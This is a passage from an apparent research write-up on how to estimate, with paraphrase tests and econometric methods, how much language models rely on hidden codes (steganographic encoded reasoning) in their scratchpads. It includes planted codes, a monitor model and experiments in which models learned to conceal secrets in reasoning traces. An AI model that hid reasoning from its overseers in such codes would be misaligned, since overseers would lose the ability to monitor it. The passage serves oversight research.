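In the distillation form, paraphrased scratchpads might make worse training material. Experiments from 2026 give some reason to expect this. Researchers fine-tuned several open models on other models' replies to everyday chat questions, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice questions. Some became much worse at competition maths, which requires long reasoning, even though the training material was unrelated to maths.

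The obvious explanation is that a model gets worse by imitating a weaker one. But Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. The researchers concluded that the training pushes a model into a style of reasoning it hasn't practised. They had several pieces of evidence:

- A small amount of training on the model's own earlier answers, again to unrelated questions, usually restored its performance quickly.
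- Starting its solution with some text from the original model also helped.
- Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm, although the model found those lists harder to predict than the chat replies.

They consider each piece weak but the combination convincing.

The model that wrote the original scratchpads was trained from the same base model as the two copies. The paraphrases add a different model's habits, so a copy could learn less from them even if there was never a code. However, the models in the 2026 experiments had already practised a style of reasoning, which paraphrasing could disrupt. A base model has had no reinforcement learning on reasoning, so switching styles may harm its performance less. Roger's gap is also small, so a large side effect is unlikely unless something else offset it.

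The remedy from those experiments was to train the weaker copy on some of the reasoning model's original text. This would spoil a paraphrase test, because it would restore any code in that text along with the familiar style. The researchers also suggest having the student model do the paraphrasing, which might keep the style familiar, but a model that knows the code could write it back in.

Roger's experiment with deleting words offers a rough comparison. Deleting 20% of the words from the scratchpads greatly reduced the score of a weaker base model trained on them. The loss was about the same for original and paraphrased scratchpads. If a fragile code had been responsible, the originals should have lost more, because they had more of the code left to lose. Most of the loss was therefore probably the cost of learning from damaged text. (This is weak evidence about codes, since a weaker base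 model may never have learned one.)

### Measuring the side effect separately

If researchers can estimate γ in a setting where a code can't be responsible for the drop, they can estimate the code's contribution as (δ − γ)/π. In the example where accuracy falls from 80% to 76% and paraphrasing breaks 40% of the codes, a side effect of 2 points would reduce the estimate from 10 points to (4 − 2)/0.4 = 5.

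The most direct method is to run the same paraphraser on text known to contain no code, as Anwar and colleagues did with the 2,000 summaries. This assumes that paraphrasing harms text equally with or without a code. That may not hold, since in their results the stronger paraphraser damaged twice as many summaries with word choice A as with either formatting code.

The assumption is harder to satisfy with scratchpads, because nobody can be sure that a reasoning model's own scratchpads contain no codes. Solutions written by people are a possible substitute, but their style would be unfamiliar to the model even before paraphrasing. Subtracting also adds noise. If δ and γ each have a standard error of 1 point and π is 0.4, subtracting raises the standard error of the result from 2.5 points to 3.5.

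Economists often look instead for people whose treatment the instrument doesn't change. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) applies this idea to a study of Catholic high schools in the United States. Being Catholic makes a pupil more likely to attend one, so it might serve as an instrument. But almost no pupils who were in public school in eighth grade went on to a Catholic high school. If being Catholic affected outcomes only through the choice of school, it should have made no difference to these pupils, but it did for three of the four outcomes in the study.

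van Kippersluis and Rietveld took the difference among those pupils as their estimate of γ. Subtracting it reduced the estimated effect of Catholic schooling on high school graduation from 25 percentage points to 1, and on college attendance from 41 to 6. Neither remaining effect was statistically significant.

In a paraphrase test, the counterpart is the set of texts whose planted code survived. If the model's accuracy on those texts falls from 80% to 78%, the estimated side effect, γ, is 2 points. This estimate applies to the texts whose code was broken only if the side effect is the same size there. It may well be larger, because codes tend to survive where the paraphraser made few changes. The estimate of γ would then be too low, and the corrected figure for the code's contribution would still be too high.

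van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider the method most credible when the subgroup is unaffected by construction. Their example is a genetic variant that raises the risk of prostate cancer, which can't affect women's health by that route. Codes that live in the meaning of a text come close to this. Meaning B survived even the stronger paraphraser with no loss of accuracy, which suggests a γ of zero. Yet the judge had found damaged content in 14% of those summaries.

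Paraphrasing did not hurt the decoder because the decoder relied on the code and did not need the damaged details. It could hurt a reasoning model much more if that model combines a code with visible calculations. γ therefore depends on the reader as well as the paraphraser.

That is also the main difficulty with using a reference model that can't read the code. Suppose such a model falls from 75% to 74% when it reads the paraphrases. Subtracting that 1 point from the tested model's 4-point drop and dividing by 0.4 gives 7.5 points. This assumes that, apart from its effect on the code, paraphrasing harms both models equally. If the reference model is related to the paraphraser, it may handle the new style better than the tested model does. If the reference model can partly read the code, the subtraction removes some of the effect researchers want to measure.

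In the loan experiment, paraphrasing changed the Sentinel's accuracy on coded summaries by at most 2.7 points but lowered the decoder's by up to 62 points. If part of the decoder's loss came from damaged comprehension rather than broken or reversed codes, subtracting the Sentinel's loss would leave much of that part in the estimate.

### Rewriting the text twice

A different approach is to make sure that both texts in the comparison have been through the paraphraser. It comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, who wanted to know how strongly a reward model responds to a single attribute of a text. (A reward model scores answers during training.) To measure the effect of sentiment, for example, they proceed as follows:

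1. Have a language model rewrite a positive review as a negative one, changing nothing else.
2. Have it rewrite the result as a positive review again.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original.

Any change that the language model makes to every text it touches is then present on both sides and cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't affect a film review's score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews and usually corrected typos without being asked. In one sample, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite and stayed at −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel seem to lower the score, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect, which is correct. As they added more typos, the estimate from a single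 rewrite became more misleading, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

They prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when making a review negative as when making it positive. Second, those changes must add to the score independently of the attribute. They stress that these conditions are sufficient, and that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

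The second assumption could easily fail for encoded reasoning. A model can't recover from a scrambled list marker by rechecking the number if the paraphrase has changed the number too. The two kinds of damage together may hurt performance far more than the sum of their separate effects.

A more basic obstacle is that the second rewrite has to restore the attribute. This is easy for sentiment and possible for a planted code. For example, a paraphraser could remove the numbered lists from a summary and then put them back. But nobody can restore a code they haven't identified, so double rewriting can give a good estimate of what a planted code contributes, but not of what an unknown one does.

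If we paraphrase twice without restoring anything, the second drop overstates the side effect, because the second pass also breaks some of the codes that survived the first. Suppose the code is worth 10 points, each pass breaks 40% of the codes that still work, and each pass has a side effect of γ points. The first pass breaks 40% of all codes and the second breaks another 24%, so the drops are 4 + γ and 2.4 + γ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1.6 points. Dividing that by the difference between the two fractions, 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, gives the correct value of 10. Treating the second drop as pure side effect would mean dividing by 0.4 instead, which gives 4.

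Even that correction works only if both passes have the same side effect. In the film review, the first rewrite fixed the typos and left none for the second to fix. In a paraphrase test, the text would likewise shift to an unfamiliar style mostly in the first pass, so the second drop would understate γ. Roger had the opposite worry about the inference-time form, that many rounds of rewriting might degrade the reasoning for reasons unrelated to a code.

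### The same trade-off inside a network

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they alter or disable part of a neural network to learn what it does. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge such interventions by their completeness, which is how thoroughly they change the targeted property, and their selectivity, which is how little they change other properties. Both run from 0 to 1.

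Canby and colleagues tested interventions on BERT, a small language model from 2018, as it chose a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions were supposed to change or remove BERT's internal record of whether the subject ("boy") is singular, without affecting its record of the nearby noun ("keys"). The researchers trained separate classifiers to read both records before and after each intervention. In the last layer, one method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Another scored 0.89 and 0.40, and a third scored 0.33 and 0.78. No method was reliable in every layer.

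For a paraphraser, completeness corresponds to π, and high selectivity to a small γ. Canby and colleagues combine their two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For an estimate that divides by π, γ/π is more useful because it is the error in that estimate. The milder paraphraser broke an average of 23% of the planted codes and the Sentinel lost 2 points, which gives an error of 8.7 points. The stronger one broke about 56%, counting the reversed code as fully broken, and the Sentinel lost 3 points, which gives an error of 5.4. So the paraphraser that damages more content might give the better estimate. The Sentinel's losses are too noisy to be sure which error is smaller, but the comparison is a reason not to choose the gentlest paraphraser automatically.

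*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same two standards to newer models, including Llama-3-8B. Earlier methods often train a classifier to find the property and then use it to steer the intervention. The paper's method uses the model's own output instead, changing the internal state so that "are" becomes more likely and "is" less likely. It achieved higher reliability than the earlier methods.

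Disabling a component can also give the rest of the network false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which only removes information. If researchers replace a component's output with its output on another sentence, the network may behave as though it had read that sentence. A paraphrase likewise gives a reasoning model false information when it swaps a list marker or relabels a yearly expense as monthly.

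Li and Janson reduce spoofing by replacing the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. Because a constant carries no information about the input, this still removes all the information the component provided. They compared this with standard methods on a task in which GPT-2 must finish a sentence with the right name. For the typical component, their method caused only 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zeros, and 18% as much as using the output from another input. They attribute all the excess damage to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage measured by the standard methods did not come from losing the component's information.

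The same logic suggests trying several strong paraphrasers and giving the most weight to the smallest drop. If they all erase the code completely and none improves the text, that drop is the closest to τ. If the code is unknown, though, the smallest drop may come from the paraphraser that left the most code intact.

Later work on interventions inside networks has focused on detecting when they mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push a network into internal states that don't occur naturally. This can activate hidden circuits whose behaviour appears to confirm the researchers' hypothesis. The paper also modifies a training loss to keep the altered states closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this reduces unnatural states in general without targeting the harmful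 ones. It provides cases where the harmful interventions are known and scores detectors on them. A similar collection of paraphrases, each labelled by whether the drop in performance came from a broken code or from other damage, would help researchers choose among the checks described above.

### Giving the side effect a range

None of these checks determines γ with certainty, so it makes sense to see how the answer changes as γ varies. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) presents methods for doing this, in which researchers state which values of γ they consider plausible instead of assuming that it is exactly zero.

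In the example, the drop is 4 points and π is 0.4. Suppose the drop has a standard error of 1 point, and treat π as known for now. For each value of γ, the code's contribution is (4 − γ)/0.4, and the 95% interval extends 4.9 points on either side:

| Side effect γ | Estimated contribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.6 to 12.4 |
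| 2 | 5 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.4 to 7.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −4.9 to 4.9 |

If a researcher believes that γ lies between 0 and 3 points, perhaps because of a control like the 2,000 uncoded summaries, they would report a contribution of between 2.5 and 10 points. To allow for noise as well, they would take the lowest and highest ends of the intervals in that range, which gives −2.4 to 14.9 points.

Once the side effect γ exceeds about 2 points, the interval in the table includes zero, and the data no longer show that the code contributes anything. This threshold is the drop minus 1.96 standard errors, so it doesn't depend on π, the fraction of the code that the paraphrase broke. Researchers who only want to know whether a code helps at all can therefore compare the drop with plausible side effects without knowing π.

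The range from −2.4 to 14.9 treats every value of γ between 0 and 3 as equally worth guarding against. Conley and colleagues also allow researchers to say that some values are more likely than others. If γ has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ω, then:

estimate = (δ − μ) / π

SE = √(SE(δ)² + ω²) / π

With a mean of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.75, about 95% of the distribution lies between 0 and 3. The estimate is then 6.25 points with a standard error of 3.1, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 12.4. This is narrower than before because the distribution gives the extremes little probability, so the narrowing is only as justified as the choice of distribution. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld propose centring the distribution on the effect in the unaffected subgroup, but they warn against relying too heavily on the resulting point estimate.

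For a safety researcher, negative values of γ matter as much as positive ones. A range of 0 to 3 excludes the possibility that paraphrasing helps. If paraphrasing can add a point by correcting mistakes or making the scratchpads easier to learn from, the highest plausible estimate in the example rises from 10 points to 12.5. With Roger's smaller fraction, the same 1-point benefit adds 5 points to the estimate.

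The calculation above also assumes that the code contributes equally in every text. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) drops that assumption and doesn't require monotonicity either. It lets researchers relax exclusion gradually, from full exclusion to no restriction, and see how the range of possible effects widens. That suits paraphrase tests better, since a code may matter much more in some texts than in others, but researchers still have to decide how large a violation of exclusion is plausible.

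## When each text loses only part of its signal

Roger's 20% can also mean that the paraphraser removes a fifth of the code from every scratchpad. No scratchpad then loses all of its code, so there are no compliers to average over, and the all-or-nothing derivation of δ/π doesn't apply. Whether dividing δ by π still works depends on how quickly accuracy falls as more of the code is removed.

Write f(s) for the model's accuracy when a share s of the code survives in every text. Accuracy is f(1) with the original texts and f(0) with the code completely erased, so the full-erasure effect is τ = f(1) − f(0). A paraphrase that breaks a fraction π leaves a share 1 − π, so the drop is δ = f(1) − f(1 − π), provided that paraphrasing does no other damage. Setting δ equal to π × τ and rearranging gives the condition for the division to work:

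f(1 − π) = (1 − π) × f(1) + π × f(0)

The right-hand side is a point on the straight line from f(0) to f(1), so δ/π equals τ only if accuracy after paraphrasing lies on that line. This is guaranteed if f is linear and would otherwise be a coincidence.

The ratio is too low if the curve is concave (above the line), because the first losses of signal do little harm. It is too high if the curve is convex (below the line), because the first losses do most of the harm.

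### Codes with spare copies and codes without

Suppose a model has to remember whether a number is even. It records the answer in three features of its text, such as the list style, the heading style and a choice between two synonyms, and later uses the majority answer. If all three records were erased, the model would have to guess, and its accuracy would fall by 10 points. Half of its guesses would be wrong, so its accuracy must be 20 points lower when it guesses wrong than when it guesses right.

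Now a paraphraser randomises each record with probability 0.2. A randomised record is still right half the time, so each record is wrong with probability 0.1. The majority is wrong if at least two records are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The drop is 0.028 × 20 = 0.56 points. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 points, when the code really contributes 10.

A brittle code has the opposite problem. Suppose the three features each hold one part of an intermediate result, which is useless unless all three parts survive. If the paraphraser destroys each part with probability 0.2, the result survives in only 0.8³ = 51.2% of texts. The drop is 0.488 × 10 = 4.88 points, and dividing by 0.2 gives 24.4.

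| Share of pieces broken | Drop, redundant code | Ratio | Drop, brittle code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 2.8 | 4.88 | 24.4 |
| 50% | 3.13 | 6.3 | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 7.04 | 8.8 | 9.92 | 12.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If paraphrasing broke exactly 20% of the code, Roger's gap of 1.4 points would imply that a code like the first contributes 25 points and a code like the second contributes 2.9 points. Twenty-five points is half of the gain from having a chain of thought.

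The table also makes comparisons of weak and strong paraphrasers harder to interpret. The estimate can rise as paraphrasers improve because the codes they newly break contribute more than the ones they broke before, but a single redundant code produces the same rise even when the texts don't differ.

Both examples assume that the paraphraser damages each piece independently, but real paraphrasers may not. One that standardises a whole scratchpad could remove all three pieces together. If it does this to 20% of texts and leaves the rest intact, both codes lose 2 points and the ratio is 10 in each case. The drop therefore depends on whether the losses cluster in a few texts or spread across all of them, as well as on the code and the average loss.

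### Counting failed messages instead of broken pieces

For the brittle code, the division works again if the divisor is the share of texts in which the message fails. That share is 48.8%, and 4.88/0.488 gives the correct 10 points. This works because each message either can be read in full or fails, even though its pieces break one at a time.

For the redundant code, paraphrasing leaves the message wrong in 2.8% of texts. Dividing the 0.56-point drop by 0.028 gives 20 points, which is the drop from a wrong message rather than a missing one. The formula for planted codes corrects for lucky guesses. A decoder would be right 97.2% of the time after paraphrasing and 50% of the time with no signal, so the fraction broken is 2.8/50 = 0.056. Dividing 0.56 by 0.056 gives 10 points, the drop from a missing message.

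Researchers should therefore measure π by whether a decoder can still recover the message. Roger's figure of "at least 20%" refers to the link between syntax and reasoning, and is closer to a share of the pieces. It doesn't show how many messages failed.

This remedy works for an unknown code only if the planted code is equally redundant. The paraphraser in the example would remove 20% of the signal from a planted code with one record per message. Applying that 20% to the model's own triple-recorded code would give 2.8 points again. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes its four formatting and word-choice codes as non-redundant because each uses a single feature, but the code that puts every sentence in the active or passive voice repeats its one bit in every sentence. A code that developed in training could combine this repetition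 with the use of several features.

The same problem can arise across the messages in a long scratchpad, which may carry dozens of them. A model could probably redo one forgotten step easily but not have room to redo ten. Accuracy would then change little when a few messages failed and fall more when many did, so dividing the drop in accuracy by the share of failed messages would underestimate how much the encoded reasoning contributes.

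### Dropouts who received some of the treatment

A version of this problem arises in trials when people leave a programme partway through. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998), in *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, work out what Bloom's division estimates in that case. Let k be the share of the treatment group who drop out. A person who completes the programme gains α, and a dropout gains vα, where v is the fraction of the full effect that partial treatment produces. Let Y be what a person would have earned without any treatment.

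1. The treatment group's average outcome is k × (average of Y + vα among dropouts) + (1 − k) × (average of Y + α among the rest).
2. Random assignment puts the same mix of people in the control group, so its average is k × (average Y among would-be dropouts) + (1 − k) × (average Y among the rest).
3. Subtracting the second from the first removes every Y. The difference is k × (average vα among dropouts) + (1 − k) × (average α among the rest).
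4. Bloom's method divides by 1 − k, which gives:

estimate = (average α among the rest) + k/(1 − k) × (average vα among dropouts)

The first term is the effect researchers want to estimate, and the second is the error. As the sample grows, the estimator converges to the sum of the two, so collecting more data won't remove the error.

Each symbol has a counterpart in a paraphrase test:

| Symbol | In the trial | In a paraphrase test |
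|---|---|---|
| 1 − k | Share who complete the programme | Share of texts whose code the paraphrase breaks completely, π |
| k | Share who drop out | Share of texts that keep some or all of their code, 1 − π |
| α | Effect of the full programme | Accuracy lost when the code in a text breaks completely |
| v | Fraction of that effect a dropout gets | Fraction of that loss that partial damage causes |
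| Average α among the rest | Effect on people who complete it | Complier effect, C |

The ratio δ/π equals C plus (1 − π)/π times the average loss from partial damage. Suppose the paraphrase completely breaks the code in 20% of texts, where the score falls by 10 points, and damages it in the rest, where the score falls by 2 points. The average drop is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points, so δ/π is 3.6/0.2 = 18. This exceeds C = 10 by 8 points, which is the 2-point partial loss multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

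The multiplier was much smaller in the trial Heckman and colleagues studied, which tested a US job-training programme for disadvantaged people. About 37% of the adult men in the treatment group never enrolled. But the programme paid training centres based on how their enrollees did, so a centre could help someone look for work and enrol them only once success seemed likely. In a sample of 307 people who never enrolled, 53% had still received some service, most often a referral to an employer.

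The men offered a place earned $566 more over 18 months than the control group, and Bloom's division gives an effect of $902. Heckman and colleagues suppose that half of the dropouts received help worth $300, an average of $150 per dropout. The multiplier is 0.37/0.63 = 0.59, so the error is $89 and the corrected effect is $813. (They add the $89 and report $990 in their table, but their formula requires subtracting it.) The correction is small compared with the standard error of $591. With Roger's 20%, the multiplier would be nearly seven times as large.

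Partial damage can also be mistaken for a side effect. In the earlier example, accuracy falls by 4 points overall, the paraphrase breaks 40% of the codes, and accuracy falls by 2 points on texts whose planted code appears to survive. If the 2-point drop is a side effect that also affects texts with broken codes, the code contributes (4 − 2)/0.4 = 5 points on those texts. If the drop comes from partial damage to the surviving codes, there is no side effect on the texts with broken codes, and the code contributes (4 − 0.6 × 2)/0.4 = 7 points. We can't tell these cases apart from the accuracy drops alone.

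Heckman and colleagues also question whether the effect on people who complete a programme is the right target. They define a second quantity, the average effect if nobody dropped out, which corresponds to τ. Estimating it requires a group in which dropping out is very rare and outcomes are otherwise typical. The counterpart would be a paraphraser that leaves almost no code intact, which would make the division unnecessary.

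### The part of the curve that the ratio measures

Economists often study treatments that come in degrees, such as years of schooling. An instrument may move some people from 10 years of school to 11, others from 11 to 12, and so on. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, show that under independence and monotonicity, the ratio of the difference in outcomes to the difference in average treatment is a weighted average of the effects of these single steps, which they call the average causal response. The weight on each step is proportional to the share of people whom the instrument moves across it.

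Their example is again quarter of birth, which affects how long compulsory attendance laws keep someone in school. Among American men born in the 1930s, those born in the fourth quarter had 0.15 more years of schooling than those born in the first, and earned about 1.3% more per week. Dividing the earnings difference by the schooling difference gives roughly 9% per year of school. The steps between 8 and 12 years of schooling get the most weight in this estimate, because the laws mainly affect high school students. The college years also get some weight, perhaps because some students whom the laws kept in school until they graduated went on to college. The 9% therefore largely reflects the value of the later years of school, so multiplying it by 12 would not give the value of a whole education.

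Dividing the drop by π involves that kind of multiplication. For the three-piece codes, the treatment is the number of pieces broken, and each step is one more piece:

| Step | Texts that reach it | Weight | Extra loss, redundant code | Extra loss, brittle code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 48.8% | 81% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Second piece | 10.4% | 17% | 5 points | 0 points |
| Third piece | 0.8% | 1% | 5 points | 0 points |

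Randomising one record of the redundant code has no effect, because the other two still form a majority. Randomising two makes the majority wrong a quarter of the time, a loss of 5 points, and randomising all three makes it wrong half the time, a loss of 10 points. The weighted averages are 0.93 points per piece for the redundant code and 8.13 for the brittle one. Multiplying these by three pieces gives the earlier figures of 2.8 and 24.4. The full-erasure effect weights all three steps equally and is 10 points for both codes.

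A test with a mild paraphraser measures the beginning of the curve, and its estimate for the end is an extrapolation. With a planted code, researchers can check for this by counting how many texts lost at least one piece, at least two, and so on. If very few of the affected texts lost more than one piece, the test provides almost no information about how much the last piece contributes.

Even when the curves are straight, texts that lose more of their code count for more in the ratio. Suppose half of the texts lose 30% of their code and the others lose 10%, and the code is worth 15 points in the first half and 5 in the second. The average loss is 20% and τ is 10 points, but the average drop is 2.5 points, and dividing it by the average loss gives 12.5 points.

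Angrist and Imbens warn that when a study records a graded treatment as a yes or no, such as whether somebody smokes at all, its estimate is at least as large as the average effect per unit. This is because the numerator includes the effect of every step, while the denominator counts only one. The threshold matters a great deal for paraphrased texts. If researchers call the brittle code "broken" only when all three pieces are gone, they divide 4.88 points by 0.008 and get 610. Counting any loss gives the correct 10, because this code stops working as soon as it loses one piece.

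### Patients who took part of their medicine

It is difficult to find the curve by comparing texts that lost a little of their code with texts that lost a lot, as a trial of a cholesterol drug illustrates. The men were supposed to take six packets a day, but many took far fewer. *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size* puts compliance at 50.8% with the drug and 67.3% with the placebo, and attributes the difference to the drug's side effects. Among the men who didn't comply with the drug, cholesterol fell 35.2% as much as it did among those who did.

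The trial randomised who was offered the drug, but each man chose his own dose, so those figures don't directly give a dose–response curve. Men who take all their medicine may also eat more carefully, and men who stop because of side effects may respond differently to the drug.

Jin and Rubin (2008), in *Principal stratification for causal inference with extended partial compliance*, reanalyse data from this trial that Efron and Feldman had used to study dose response. Principal stratification groups patients by how they would behave under each assignment. One group might contain the men who would take 50% of their doses if assigned the drug and 80% if assigned the placebo. Assignment doesn't change which group a man belongs to, so comparing drug with placebo within a group is fair. But the statistician has to model the groups, because nobody can observe how much placebo a man on the drug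 would have taken.

Even when the groups are known, the comparison gives only the effect of the half dose on men who would take half. Estimating what a full dose would have done for them requires assumptions about how the groups relate. Jin and Rubin state precise assumptions that would be enough, but consider them debatable for this trial.

The four types of text in the discussion of monotonicity are principal strata for a code that either works or is broken. When codes can break partially, a stratum is a pair of surviving shares, for example 90% after the milder paraphraser and 40% after the stronger one. Researchers with a planted code can observe both numbers, so they are in an easier position than the doctors. But texts in this example stratum only show what happens between 90% and 40%. Texts that fall to 10% might show more of the curve, or they might just come from harder problems.

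Researchers can avoid this by damaging a randomly chosen share of a planted code in each text, from none to all of it, and plotting the model's accuracy at each level of damage. The amount of damage then doesn't depend on the text, so the plot is f(s) for that code.

### Enciphering a fifth of the words

Anwar and colleagues did something similar with ordinary reasoning. They had a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, write out solutions to problems, with the mathematical expressions spelled out in words. They then enciphered each word with a chosen probability, using Rot13, which shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The same model, or a 3-billion-parameter version, read the partly enciphered solution and had to answer immediately.

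They used school maths problems (GSM8k), harder multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and a puzzle about tracking a coin. In a separate task, they inserted phrases such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some solutions, and the reader had to judge whether a solution contained one. The last column divides the drop at 20% by 0.2, as a paraphrase test would. If the curve were straight, the last two columns would be equal.

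| Task | Reader | Drop, 20% of words enciphered | Drop, all words enciphered | Ratio at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14B | 3.6 | 64.1 | 18.0 |
| School maths | 3B | 13.7 | 78.4 | 68.5 |
| Multiple choice | 14B | 3.8 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Multiple choice | 3B | 7.7 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| Coin tracking | 14B | 1.4 | 49.5 | 7.0 |
| Coin tracking | 3B | 4.7 | 38.1 | 23.5 |
| Phrase in maths solution | 14B | 16.3 | 44.6 | 81.5 |
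| Phrase in multiple-choice solution | 14B | 13.4 | 38.0 | 67.0 |

The coin-tracking result for the larger model happens to match Roger's arithmetic exactly. Dividing the 1.4-point drop by the fraction, 20%, gives 7. The full effect is 49.5 points.

Finding a phrase showed the opposite pattern, with a ratio nearly twice the full effect. This is probably because a solution repeats its intermediate results and gives a reader plenty of context for guessing a scrambled word, whereas the phrase is short and appears once. So the same kind of damage can produce a concave or convex curve, depending on what the reader needs from the text.

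The reader's ability matters too. In all three problem-solving tasks, the ratio was a smaller share of the full effect for the 14B model than for the 3B model. In school maths, it was 28% for the 14B model and 87% for the 3B model. The larger model was presumably better at filling in what it couldn't read. If stronger models are also better at reconstructing their own damaged codes, dividing by π will understate encoded reasoning more as models improve.

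Another version of the experiment also shows that the share of changed words can be a poor measure of how much signal a text has lost. When the researchers didn't spell out the mathematics in words, enciphering every word with rot13 lowered accuracy on school maths only from 91% to 90%, because rot13 leaves digits alone and the numbers carried nearly everything the reader needed.

These curves show how well a model copes with scrambled English, not with a hidden code, and Rot13 is a well-known cipher that the model may partly be able to read. The damage also affected words independently, while a paraphraser tends to change a feature throughout a text. Unlike a reasoning model, the reader couldn't work anything out before answering. The full drop in school maths also includes some harm from confusion, since accuracy was 28% with a completely enciphered solution and 32% with no solution.

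Roger's experiment with deleted words gives a second, rougher curve. Deleting 5% of the words from the training scratchpads slightly reduced the performance of the base model trained on them, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. If the loss were proportional to the share of words deleted, the second loss would be four times the first. Roger's description suggests a steeper fall than that, but "slightly" is too vague to confirm this. Most of the loss probably came from damage to ordinary reasoning, as discussed earlier, so the curve for encoded reasoning could have a different shape.

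### One model trained on many damaged texts

In the distillation form of the test, even a perfect curve for individual texts would not be enough, because one copy learns from all the scratchpads together and the texts interfere with one another. The experimental unit is therefore the trained copy, and its treatment is the whole collection of scratchpads.

A copy may therefore learn the whole code from damaged examples. In the stock code, for example, the list style records whether a number is even. If the paraphraser randomises the style of a fifth of the lists, half of those will still match the number by chance. The style then matches the number in 90% of the training examples, which is an easy pattern to learn from thousands of scratchpads.

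How the copy uses the pattern depends partly on how it chooses its words. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write the right list and follow it every time. This fully restores the code, so the drop and the ratio are both zero, even though the paraphraser broke a fifth of the signal.

If the copy instead samples in proportion to what it saw, it writes the right list 90% of the time and follows whichever list it wrote 90% of the time. It then picks the right step in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A copy without the code would be right 50% of the time, so this copy loses 18 of the 50 points the code provides, or 36%. If the code adds 10 points of accuracy, the drop is 3.6 and the ratio is 18. Roger tested at temperature 1, which is closer to this second case. But reasoning models often recheck their work, and a copy that does so could recover some of the loss.

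The two meanings of "20% broken" are also hard to tell apart here. If the paraphraser randomises every list in a fifth of the scratchpads, the overall match is 90%, the same as when the damage is spread evenly. But the copy might be able to distinguish the damaged scratchpads, for example by their stiff phrasing. It could then imitate the mixture and use the code in about 80% of its own solutions, in which case dividing by 0.2 would be correct.

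There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. In the cipher-training experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on different numbers of enciphered reasoning traces and tested how often it could recover a secret from the traces it then wrote. It succeeded 49% of the time after 2,000 training traces, 81% after 3,000, 90% after 4,000 and 87% after 5,000. Training on 4,000 traces instead of 5,000, a fifth fewer, did not lower the success rate, which fits the idea that a model can learn a whole code from part of the data.

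That evidence is weak, however. Success fell to 24% after 6,000 traces, so the relationship isn't simple. Each model was also reading its own writing, which may have become harder to decode with more training. And a missing example does less harm than a corrupted one, which teaches the copy that the code is unreliable. Roger's deletions are a closer match, because the damaged text stays in the training set. The base model did not compensate for the damage in that experiment, which Roger took to show that base models struggle to imitate heavily degraded scratchpads well enough to keep their performance. But missing words are much more disruptive than a few switched list markers.

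The experiment suggested earlier breaks a planted code in a growing share of the scratchpads. It would therefore need a second version that spreads the same damage across all of them. The experiment would also need several training runs at each level of damage, because two runs on identical data can differ in whether the copy picks up the code. The published tests compare one copy trained on originals with one trained on paraphrases. Their error bars are based on the number of test answers, so they leave out this variation between runs.

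## Bounds when the fraction broken is unknown

If nobody knows how much of the code a paraphraser broke, the drop in accuracy can rule out some values for the code's contribution but can't give a single figure. Partial identification means reporting the whole range of values that the data and the stated assumptions allow. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, illustrates it with a problem that the economist Charles Manski studied in 1989, estimating the share of people homeless on a given date who have a home six months later. Interviewers can't find everyone again. Suppose they find 70% of the original sample, and half of those people, or 35% of the sample, now have a home. The share for the whole sample is then between 35%, if none of the missing people have a home, and 65%, if all of them do.

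Assuming that the missing people resemble the others gives 50%, but the interviews can't test that assumption. A larger sample would make the 35% and the 65% more precise without bringing them closer together. Molinari recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the range. Readers can then see how much a conclusion depends on an assumption they may not share.

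### With no information about the fraction

In the running example, the model gets 80% of problems right with its original texts and 76% with paraphrases. Suppose that researchers know nothing about π, the share of texts whose code the paraphrase broke, but accept exclusion, so the whole drop comes from broken codes. Writing C for the code's average contribution where it breaks and S for its average contribution where it survives, the full-erasure effect is:

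τ = π × C + (1 − π) × S = δ + (1 − π) × S

If breaking the code would not improve the model's performance on average over the surviving texts, S can't be negative, so τ is at least δ, or 4 points. This condition could fail if, for example, the model relied on its list markers when rechecking the number would have worked better.

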